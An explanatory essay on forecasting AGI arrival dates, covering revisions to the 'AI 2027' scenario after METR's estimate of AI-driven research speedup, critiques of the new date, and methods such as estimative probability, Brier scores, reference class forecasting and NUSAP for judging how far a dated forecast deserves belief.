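By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, because SWE-Bench had been one of the slowest measures. It makes sense to stop grading predictions that newer ones have replaced, but the two overall figures aren't strictly comparable.

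They thought the early-2026 part of the story, headed "Coding Automation", was very accurate, and the mid-2026 part less so. By mid-2026 in the story, China has merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, and OpenBrain can protect itself against organised criminals and disgruntled employees. Neither seemed to have happened, although the authors noted that they weren't experts on China. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

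For a forecast with this much detail, that is a good record. But the story's changes in 2025 and 2026 are mostly gradual, and many people who doubted the ending could have accepted them. The story's intelligence explosion comes in 2027 and depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which in August was still well behind schedule.

### "After all"

Three months later it seemed to be ahead. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

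The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues got the same figure and calculated that the scenario doesn't reach this level until five months later. Under their August model, a speed-up this large by November had been very unlikely.

Being five months ahead on this measure does not rule out being behind on others. The figure is also easy to misreport. The summary of the Chinese article states that the *forecast* for the superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier, although the article itself explains the figure correctly. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by more than that, from even odds by the end of 2028 to a likely arrival during 2027. The summary therefore understated the change, whereas newspapers in January had overstated another revision.

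All of the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They had used several methods to date the researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
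| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed to predict the present. The model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up, so fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs would be kept, and those runs have unusual inputs. If METR's estimate is too high, the authors have kept the wrong runs. They looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion, and warned that they had written the post quickly.

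The words "After All" in the post's subtitle imply that they had predicted 2027, dropped that prediction and then returned to it, which is close to the story they had corrected in January. The subtitle also leaves out the condition, even though in the post they urge companies and governments to make that condition false by slowing down.

### Objections to the new date

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought "AI 2027" was right to choose earlier dates but went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He considered a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 as bad as one that assumes nothing will happen that year.

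Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, later made a more detailed criticism in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He pointed out that METR had studied only whether AI was speeding up AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master medicine, law or management. People who expect AGI to take decades often give that as their reason, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, but it doesn't affect the forecast for the AI researcher.

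His other objections apply to both forecasts. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but it had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thought the computing power for experiments had very probably grown faster than usual, because a company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that if it had grown at twice its normal rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even without extra help from AI.

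Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI sped up their work. In October, they reported in informal emoji polls that it made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier assumed a factor of seven, which was enough to explain most of the acceleration. He then worked out that if seven were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, and he didn't think its researchers would agree. He also suspected that people who happily write "12x" would hesitate to claim they were 1,100% more productive.

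Tadepalli used an OpenAI survey to get a more realistic figure. The median researcher surveyed would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI. From this he calculated that AI made researchers about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But the survey asked researchers to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so these figures leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave them. He expected the true figure to be somewhat higher.

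His two explanations together account for a factor of about 1.4 (1.24 times 1.12), well short of METR's central estimate of 1.9. Either AI is helping more than he thinks, something else is contributing, or METR's estimate is too high. The last is possible, since some of METR's calculations gave a figure as low as 1.1. His objections are a good reason to be less sure that AI caused most of the acceleration, and so to give 2027 a lower probability than the authors do, but they don't justify going back to the August forecast as if METR had found nothing.

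Tadepalli also noted that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals' public models, which would be surprising if the company with the best internal AI were widening its lead. He accepted that Google might still be behind on unreleased models.

Even he simplified the forecast he was criticising. He summarised it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, but a range of 35% to 65% includes probabilities below one half. Someone who put the probability at 35% could agree with the title of his essay.

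Readers who judge the 2025 forecast by its title could misjudge its authors. If AI that outdoes top experts arrives in December 2027, the title will look exactly right, even though Kokotajlo's median was several months too late and Lifland's more than three years. If it arrives at the end of 2029, the title will look two years too early, but Lifland's median will still have been too late.

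## Should forecasters stop giving dates?

Forecasters should keep giving dates, but as deadlines with a probability. People can check and use "a 54% chance by the end of 2030", while "2030" alone leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Critics of dated forecasts make some good points, though most apply to years given without a probability.

### Why words aren't enough

A forecaster who dislikes numbers can write "likely" or "a real possibility" instead, but readers take such phrases to mean very different odds. Sherman Kent discovered this while helping to write US intelligence estimates, as he describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, one estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour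 of an attack, and the planner had assumed much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the board that had worked on the estimate how likely they had thought an attack was when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

A vague phrase also caused trouble ten years later, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that America's military chiefs privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he thought they meant the odds were good.

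Kent's solution was a chart that matched five levels of probability to fixed phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. He had started with 11 levels but decided that the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. They also said that many readers would ignore his definitions, which Kent admitted. However, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but a lot of disagreement about other expressions.

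Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and he treated "could" as a synonym. By that rule, "AGI could arrive by 2030" means the writer can't estimate the odds. Most readers don't know the rule, so a writer who has an estimate should state it.

### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasters lose when they use broad categories. They analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Forecasters answered in percentages, and the researchers rounded each answer to the middle of a broader category, as if the forecaster could choose only from a few phrases.

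They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average score.

| Categories | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
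|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal size | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters lost the most. Their percentage losses are so high partly because their original scores were often close to zero. A 98% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.0004. With only two categories, that forecast becomes 75% and scores 0.0625, which is 156 times as high. The median loss for superforecasters with two categories was still 142%.

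Most people's forecasts lost very little accuracy, however, when rounded to seven categories. Even the average superforecaster could reliably use only about 11, which is roughly like rounding to the nearest ten percentage points. Finer distinctions may contain some information, but too little for the researchers' test to detect. The results therefore strongly support being more specific than "likely" or "unlikely", but give much less support for saying 37% instead of 40%.

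Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that "false precision" can be a real concern, but that using too few categories throws away the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

This is a good argument for precise probabilities on questions that people can soon settle, but it is much weaker for AGI forecasts. The average forecast in the tournament was for a question that closed 76 days later, and the end of 2030 is about 20 times as far away. Friedman and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their data whether precision helps over several years.

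The tournament's organisers could also identify the superforecasters by checking their results, which nobody can do for AGI until it arrives.

The tournament also differs from most AI headlines in that the question writers set the deadlines and the forecasters supplied only the probabilities. The study therefore supports forecasts such as "35% by the end of 2028", but it doesn't show that anyone can usefully choose between 2029 and 2031 as the date for AGI, let alone give a date to two decimal places.

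### Two kinds of 50%

A precise number can make a guess sound carefully worked out. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes keeping the number but adding the forecast's resilience, meaning how far the number would probably move after more thought or evidence. In one of the post's examples, a forecaster gives a 37% chance but expects that an hour's thought could raise or lower it by a factor of two. Changing 37% to "fairly unlikely" would remove information without showing how much the estimate might change.

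A 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 is a less stable forecast than a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads. Thinking about the coin for another year won't change its forecast, but one set of test results could move the AGI forecast to 40% or 60%.

The AGI forecast and the coin toss, both at 50%, justify the same bet today, but only the AGI forecast gives the buyer a reason to wait. Suppose a ticket costs £50 and pays £100 if the event happens, so that a ticket for either event is worth its price on average. Before buying an AGI ticket, the buyer can wait for a report that is equally likely to move the forecast to 30% or 70%, and the ticket price won't change. If the forecast rises, the buyer gets a ticket worth £70 for £50, a gain of £20. If it falls, the buyer doesn't buy. Waiting is therefore worth £10 on average for AGI and nothing for the coin, because a report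 wouldn't change the coin's odds.

The two possible new forecasts, 30% and 70%, have to average 50%, because a forecaster who expects the report to raise the forecast on average should raise it now. So resilience describes the likely size of the next change, but not its direction.

A forecast can also be very uncertain and still be resilient. A radioactive atom with a half-life of ten years has a median decay date ten years from now, and the middle half of its distribution runs from about four to twenty years. The range is wide, but a physicist has no reason to expect to revise it. A forecaster could have the same distribution for AGI and move it by several years after reading one report.

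Past revisions give a rough idea of how much a forecaster's date is likely to move. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI three times in the year after "AI 2027" came out, by about a year or more each time. In April 2026 he could have said "mid-2029, but this will probably move by a year or more within months". Readers could have checked that statement against his next few revisions, without waiting for AGI.

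A drawback of Lewis's proposal is that the resilience estimate is another guess, and a reporter can easily cut it. Without it, "37%" could mislead people more than "roughly 40%" would. The proposal works best when the forecaster controls what readers see.

### "The client needs a point"

The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that go beyond the evidence "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that isn't credible. He introduced the term to policy analysis in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011). *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed laws will affect the US budget.

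In March 2017 the office predicted that a healthcare bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but didn't give a range. Another economist had written that for many predictions about tax changes, an honest analyst could report a number twice or half as large. The same margin for the healthcare bill would put the deficit reduction anywhere from about $169 billion to $674 billion.

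"AGI in 2030" has the same fault, and forecasters have less evidence about AGI than budget analysts have about healthcare spending. Forecasters often defend a single number by saying that people want one. An economist told Manski at a conference in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

Manski replies that few people are psychologically unable to cope with uncertainty, citing estimates that at most 7% of people ever have an anxiety disorder that includes this problem. The reply is weak because people without a disorder can still find a wide range useless, and many people prefer a narrow range even when it is wrong.

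He has a better answer to the claim that a single number makes decisions simpler. Anyone who treats one outcome as certain has no reason to hedge or look for more information. A government that plans only for AGI in 2030 won't prepare for it to arrive in 2028, and it won't pay for research into whether 2030 is right.

Some organisations need a single figure. Accountants have to enter one in the books, and the US government needs one population figure for each state to share out seats in the House of Representatives. Manski accepts this but wants forecasters to publish a range alongside the figure, such as one that the result has a 10% chance of falling below and a 10% chance of falling above. He is arguing for better dates, so a forecaster can agree with him and still give them.

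Forecasters can also answer "I don't know". Kent describes how hard this was for intelligence officers. If they said something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were paid for, or threatened to ask someone who knew even less. A number an expert gives under this pressure can be worse than no number, because other people will base plans on it.

But most people know something about when AGI will arrive. Someone who says "I don't know" may still be almost sure that it won't arrive next week and fairly sure that it won't arrive next year. Those are forecasts worth stating. If experts give no forecasts, people may make their own and assume that AGI must be a long way off.

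Part of the dispute comes from treating dates and probabilities alike. Friedman and colleagues point out that forecasters can reduce an uncertain probability to one number but shouldn't do the same with an uncertain quantity. Someone who thinks the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 30% and 50%, with no reason to favour any part of that range, can use 40% when making a decision today. An arrival date is a quantity, so "2035" is a poor substitute for "between 2028 and 2050".

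Manski could object that people may not have good grounds even for that 40%. Decision theorists have rules that don't need probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. These rules still require a list of what might happen, so a planner would need to know which arrival dates are plausible.

### Decisions that don't depend on the date

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that people already know enough to act, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people treat the median date as a deadline and abandon projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029 for quicker but worse ones.

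The invented forecaster from the first section, whose median was in mid-2030, shows why this is a mistake. A project that finishes at the end of 2030 still has a 46% chance of finishing before AGI, so if it is worth 100 points when it finishes in time, its expected value is 46. A project that finishes at the end of 2027 has an 80% chance of being in time, but if it is worth only 50 points, its expected value is 40. The slower project is the better choice, although it finishes after the median date.

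Elmore is right about this, but the calculation needs probabilities for more than one year. That is a reason to plan around a fuller forecast instead of a single date.

In reply to Elmore, the commenter tlevin listed decisions that depend on timing. Campaigners need to know which US administration will be in power, donors have to decide when to spend their money, and students have to decide whether they have time for graduate school. Elmore agreed that planning a career was one of the better reasons to think about dates, but she mainly objected to using dates to choose policies. Another commenter supported her with a good example. If 90% of people are going to lose their jobs, the commenter argued, the government needs the same policies whether it happens in five years or seven.

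Even the case for a pause depends on a rough date. Elmore writes that the risk of catastrophe is "too high and too close". If AGI were certain to be a century away, it would be much harder to argue for stopping work now, though her plan would still make sense if the date were wrong by several years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, recommends using AGI forecasts to prepare for a range of futures. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the paper proposes treating early AGI the same way. It advises governments to invest in technical expertise, testing and monitoring, which would be useful whenever AGI arrived. They should also choose warning signs that would make them rethink their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take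 several weeks on its own.

The paper calls the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". This is reasonable for deciding whether to start preparing, but not for a government programme that takes three years to build. A programme started in January 2027 would be ready for AGI in 2030 but far too late for AGI in 2027. The paper also notes that better unemployment insurance and retraining would take years to set up, and that many preparations wouldn't be ready in time if the earliest forecasts were right.

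Warning signs don't remove the need for forecasts either. Suppose a government takes "several weeks" to mean 80 hours of work. If public models' time horizons on METR's tests keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will rise from 27 hours to 80 by May 2027. AI may not manage real projects of that length until later, but a government that needs a year to respond should choose an earlier warning sign.

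RAND's researchers suggest that forecasters make their dates more useful by adding conditions. A minister who knows only that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some year still doesn't know what to do about it. Knowing how that chance would change if governments restricted the supply of AI chips, for example, would help more.

They also warn that a forecast can change what it predicts. Early dates attract money and talent to AI, which may bring AGI closer. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, but companies came to use it as a schedule to keep up with. A forecaster who fears AGI therefore has a reason not to publish an early date. But a shared date could help governments and safety researchers prepare together, and it's hard to know which effect would be larger.

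### Forecasters and headline writers

A forecaster has room to define the milestone, give probabilities for several deadlines, state any conditions and say how resilient the forecast is. A headline writer may have only ten words, which is too few for a distribution but enough for "Forecaster sees 54% chance of AGI by end of 2030". Headline writers should keep the probability with the date and not change "could" to "will". Manski treats exaggerated reporting as a separate fault from the analyst's own false certainty.

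Journalists can't restore what the forecaster left out. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office said that its estimate was uncertain but not by how much, so a careful reporter had no official range to print. Forecasters who choose their own titles, as with "AI 2027", have a journalist's duties as well as a forecaster's.

Kent and his colleagues once had to estimate how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. They explained in the text that the figures were based on assumptions, but they worried that someone would separate the tables from the explanation, so they printed a warning in red across the tables. An AI forecaster can similarly put the probability beside the date in the title and on the chart.

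## How can a reader work out how much belief a dated forecast deserves?

A reader can start with the forecaster's probability, check what it depends on, and then combine it with a guess at how likely the event is if the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. For a recent forecast that AI will beat top human experts before 2028, this lowers the probability from 50% to about 27%. Other reasonable guesses give results from 16% to 39%, so checking what the forecast depends on matters more than the final number.

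### Restore what the headline left out

Readers should first find the milestone, probability and any conditions that a headline may leave out, because they can't judge a forecast without knowing what would make it right or wrong. For example, a headline might read "AI to overtake human experts by 2027, forecasters say". In November 2026, the AI 2027 team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or surpass the best experts at virtually every mental task before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much.

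That condition could easily fail, and some of the forecasters want it to fail. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July their group, AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research.

Forecasters often leave such conditions unstated. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, point out that an expert who predicts a company's revenue usually assumes there will be no war, depression or sabotage. If one of these happens, the expert says "all bets are off". The expert's range of likely revenues was therefore too narrow, because it covered only normal times.

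### Find out what kind of date it is

The next step is to find the forecaster's range and check whether the date is a mode, a median or an "as soon as". Only a median implies a specific probability, a 50% chance that the event happens by that date.

When a date comes from a model, a reader also needs to check what kind of date it is. AI Futures Project distinguishes between the date its model gives when every input has its median value, the median of many simulations, and the forecasters' overall view after they have adjusted for what the model leaves out. The first two can differ a lot. Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a median date of 2030. Entering the medians gives 2030, but there is only a 25% chance that both will have happened by then, so the median of the simulations would be later.

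The range is probably too narrow, especially for distant dates. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* describes how Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analyzed professional forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. The forecasters gave ranges that were too wide for periods under a year, but for one to two years ahead they gave too little probability to results far from their main forecast. There is little reason to expect AGI forecasters to do better, since they get none of the frequent feedback that economists get on their forecasts.

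### Change the least certain input

If the date comes from a model, a reader can change the input that seems least certain and see how far the date moves. If it moves by years, it depends heavily on that input, however carefully the forecaster chose the others.

The uplift formula that Lifland and colleagues published in August is easy to test this way. It uses how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The table starts from Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs and varies them one at a time.

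| Input | Kokotajlo's value | New value | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | May 2028 |
| Required uplift | 20x | 32x | September 2028 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift | 2x | 4x | September 2027 |
| Current uplift | 2x | 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

All the new values come from the group's August post, including the required uplift of 32x, which is an output of its full model. Changing the current uplift moves the date most, by more than two and a half years. The biggest uncertainty in this forecast is therefore how much AI helps programmers today, and measuring that better would improve the forecast more than further argument about 2028.

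Several inputs can be wrong at once. A current uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months give a date of May 2027, while a current uplift of 1.04x and a required uplift of 32x give August 2030.

### Grade where each input came from

Changing an input shows how much it affects the forecast, but a reader also needs to know how far to trust the input. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who studied the use of science in policy, devised a notation for recording how far a number can be trusted. It is called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

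The numeral, unit and spread are familiar from ordinary measurements, such as "30 kilometres, give or take 5". The assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is. The pedigree records how people produced the number, for example by measuring something, running a model or guessing. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, links spread with inexactness, assessment with unreliability, and pedigree with ignorance, meaning the limits of what anyone knows about the subject.

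Users often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For evidence, a 4 might mean many direct measurements and a 1 an educated guess. Here is a possible entry for Kokotajlo's August date for the Automated Coder:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | November 2027 |
| Unit | Median arrival date, if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible |
| Spread | 50% chance by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
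| Assessment | Fairly low: two colleagues who used the same model chose January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Pedigree: relevance | 2 out of 4: speeding up programmers is related to replacing them, but isn't the same |
| Pedigree: evidence | 1 out of 4: mostly staff surveys and personal judgement |
| Pedigree: method | 2 out of 4: the model is public, but forecasters disagree about how to build one |
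| Pedigree: testing | 1 out of 4: the model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's November report implied |

These scores are one reader's opinion, and another reader could fairly give the method a 3. Their main use is to show where the date is weakest, here in its evidence and testing, and a total of "6 out of 16" would hide that.

A spread shows only how sure the forecaster is, so it helps to keep the assessment separate from it. Eli Lifland's 90% date is about 40 years later than Kokotajlo's, although they share a model and most of their evidence. A reader who saw only Kokotajlo's spread would think the date was much more certain than it is.

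### Check which way past forecasts were wrong

A forecaster's record can show whether their dates tend to be too early or too late. Going by Todd's check of recent AI forecasts, a reader might move a company leader's date a little later and a superforecaster's a little earlier.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but AI Futures Project's newest model predicted slower progress than had occurred by November 2026. In April, the project had already moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. These errors are a reason to use a wider range than the project's, but they don't show whether the date should be earlier or later.

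A forecaster's judgement may also have a better record than their model. When AI 2027 came out, the model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, for December 2028. Lifland chose 2030 instead because the model might contain unknown mistakes. By August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, although nobody will know until the milestone is reached.

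### Compare it with similar cases

People who make a plan usually think about its details and forget how similar plans turned out. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was perhaps the biggest mistake in intuitive prediction. Someone predicting a new novel's sales will think about its plot and author, but should also look up how well similar novels usually sell.

Kahneman once made this mistake while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). Everyone on the team wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert, who had also guessed between 18 and 30 months, thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried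 on anyway and finished eight years later.

Reference class forecasting turns the expert's second answer into a method. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects (the reference class), finds out how they turned out, and works out where the new project probably belongs among them.

Flyvbjerg helped the British government apply this to transport. Data from 172 finished road projects showed that a new road needed 15% added to its budget to have an even chance of staying within it, and 32% to have an 80% chance. The figures for rail were 40% and 57%. In 2004 the promoters of a new Edinburgh tram line expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Applying the rail figures to their basic estimate of £255 million gave £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

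Kahneman and Tversky also wanted to keep what the expert knew about the particular case. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor thinks they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into a score that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction:

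2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

The corrected forecast moves 60% of the way from the class average to the editor's guess:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

A forecaster's range for one case should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where r is the correlation between past predictions and results. A forecaster with some skill, say a correlation of 0.4, should therefore still give a range 92% as wide as one based on the class alone.

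### Which class does AGI belong to?

AGI has no obvious reference class. Kahneman and Tversky described the same problem with forecasting the date of a cure for leukaemia, which has hardly any similar cases to learn from. Nobody can calculate r for AGI forecasts either, because AGI hasn't arrived.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with fusion power plants in *Reference class forecasting*. Nobody has built one, so some researchers suggest comparing them with other projects that were just as new and complicated. Someone forecasting AI could make the same kind of comparison with the first nuclear reactors, for example, but each reactor was a single project with a budget, while AGI might come from gradual improvements by many companies.

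For such cases, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing a different quantity. New products may have little in common, but a forecaster can still compare the percentage by which each one went over budget. A reader of AI forecasts can likewise compare how long predicted developments took with how long they were forecast to take. If the chance of AI that beats experts before 2028 is 50%, the median date is the end of 2027, about 13 months after the forecast. The table applies three past records to those 13 months.

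| Reference class | Actual time compared with forecast | New median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders' predictions for six months ahead | 1 to 3 times as long | End of 2027 to early 2030 |
| AI 2027's story up to August 2026 | 1.1 to 1.4 times as long | Early to mid-2028 |
| Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath test | At most a quarter as long | March 2027 or earlier |

The last row is one forecast about one test, which is hardly a class, and progress on a maths test may be weak evidence of when AI will match experts at everything. But the row shows how easily the choice of class can decide the answer. A sceptic could pick the first row and an enthusiast the last, and both could say they had used the historical record. Readers should choose their classes before looking at what each one implies, and report more than one.

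Flyvbjerg admits that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that reference class forecasting can miss extreme results that have no precedent. This weakness is minor for a tram line but serious for AGI, which would be such a result.

### Compare methods that could disagree

When several methods give the same date, the agreement counts as evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when the AI Futures Project's three methods agreed in August. He reported choosing the inputs without working out what dates they would give.

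Lifland and colleagues wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, but that they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland was the exception, having seen the results of the simple uplift formula before choosing inputs for the full version.

Kokotajlo's fourth method was to compare events with the AI 2027 story. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same group wrote the story and graded its accuracy.

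Surveys are more independent, and they give much later dates. Their milestones differ too much for a reader to average the dates, but a survey can help the reader estimate how likely early arrival would be if AI 2027's reasoning were wrong. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answers gave a 10% chance that machines would be doing every task within five or ten years, depending on how the question was asked. That implies a chance of 10% or less by 2028.

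### Work out a number

Suppose a reader has followed these steps and decides that there is a 60% chance that the authors' reasoning is sound. If it is, the reader accepts their forecast, using 50% as the middle of their range. If it isn't, the reader puts the chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 5%, which is roughly in line with the survey. Together these give

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

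or 32%. But this still assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the reader thinks there is an 85% chance of that, and ignores the possibility that the AI arrives despite a slowdown, the final figure is

0.32 × 0.85 = 0.27

or 27%. The next table shows how much it depends on each guess.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Trust the reasoning 30% instead of 60% | 16% |
| Trust the reasoning 90% | 39% |
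| Use the low end of the authors' range (35%) | 20% |
| Use the high end (65%) | 35% |
| Put the chance at 20% if the reasoning is wrong | 32% |
| Put the chance of no slowdown at 60% | 19% |

The reader chose all of these weights, so the result is no better than the reader's judgement. "About a quarter, perhaps anywhere from 15% to 40%" describes it better than "27%", which looks like a measurement.

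This calculation has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the book. It starts at 5% and moves 60% of the way towards 50%. The editor could check the 0.6 against old manuscripts, but nobody can make a similar check for AGI.

Forecasters may have already allowed for mistakes in their reasoning, so a reader who discounts for the same mistakes would count them twice. In August, Brendan Halstead, who works with Kokotajlo and Lifland, thought their model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Assuming the same 5% chance if the model is wrong, that amounts to giving the model a weight of about 85%. A reader who starts from Halstead's 60% should therefore discount it less than the model's 70%.

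The chance of a slowdown also depends on how AI develops. Governments are more likely to intervene if AI that beats experts looks close, so 85% may be too high in the futures where such AI would otherwise arrive before 2028. In that case, 27% would be too high as well.

### Ask which decision would change

The last step is to ask whether any decision depends on the answer. Suppose a government can spend £1 million now on preparations that would prevent £10 million of damage if AI that outperforms experts arrived before 2028, and would otherwise be useless. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance is above 10%. Since 16%, 27% and 39% all exceed 10%, officials who disagree about how far to trust the forecast can still agree to spend the money.

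If the preparations would prevent only £4 million of damage, the chance has to be above 25% to justify them. The government should just about go ahead at 27% but not at 16%, so the decision now depends on the weights. It makes sense to look harder at the forecast, or to find a cheaper plan that would be worth carrying out at either figure.

### Two common mistakes

Adding five years to every AI date, as someone who knows about Herbert Simon's failed prediction might do, would have made many of the forecasts people checked in 2026 less accurate. For example, AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics about 28 years before researchers' median date, so adding five years would have increased the error to about 33 years.

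Adding extra time has another fault, even for projects that tend to run late. Kahneman and Tversky found that people usually add too little because they stay too close to their first estimate. The method therefore tends to correct too little when a date is too early, and it increases the error when a date is already too late.

The calculation above avoids this because it can raise a forecast as well as lower it. If a sceptic gave a 1% chance of AI beating experts before 2028, the same weights would raise that chance to 2.6% before allowing for a slowdown. A reader who distrusts a forecaster should move towards what they would believe without the forecast, whether that is higher or lower.

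Readers can also mistake wide uncertainty for a late date. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2035 for AGI. One is almost sure it will arrive between 2032 and 2038. The other gives it a 25% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 25% chance after 2050. The second forecaster is much less certain but has far more reason to prepare for AGI in the 2020s.

The 5% in the worked example could contain this mistake, because it is based on the assumption that if the authors' reasoning is wrong, AI will probably arrive later than they expect. But their August model was wrong because it underestimated how much AI would speed up research. If their reasoning has a similar fault now, the chance that AI arrives before 2028 could be above 50%.

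### Does any of this improve people's judgement?

Reference class forecasting has the best evidence, though almost all of it concerns the cost of engineering projects. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found that the method usually made forecasts more accurate, as it did for 420 public buildings in Turkey. But a study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, because existing forecasts were already fairly good. A study of a large Danish project found that it didn't improve the estimates, and a study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have prevented some bad investments but also some good ones.

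The review also cites an earlier one that found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. Predicting when a new technology will arrive is very different from predicting what a building will cost, so success with buildings is only weak evidence that the method works for AI.

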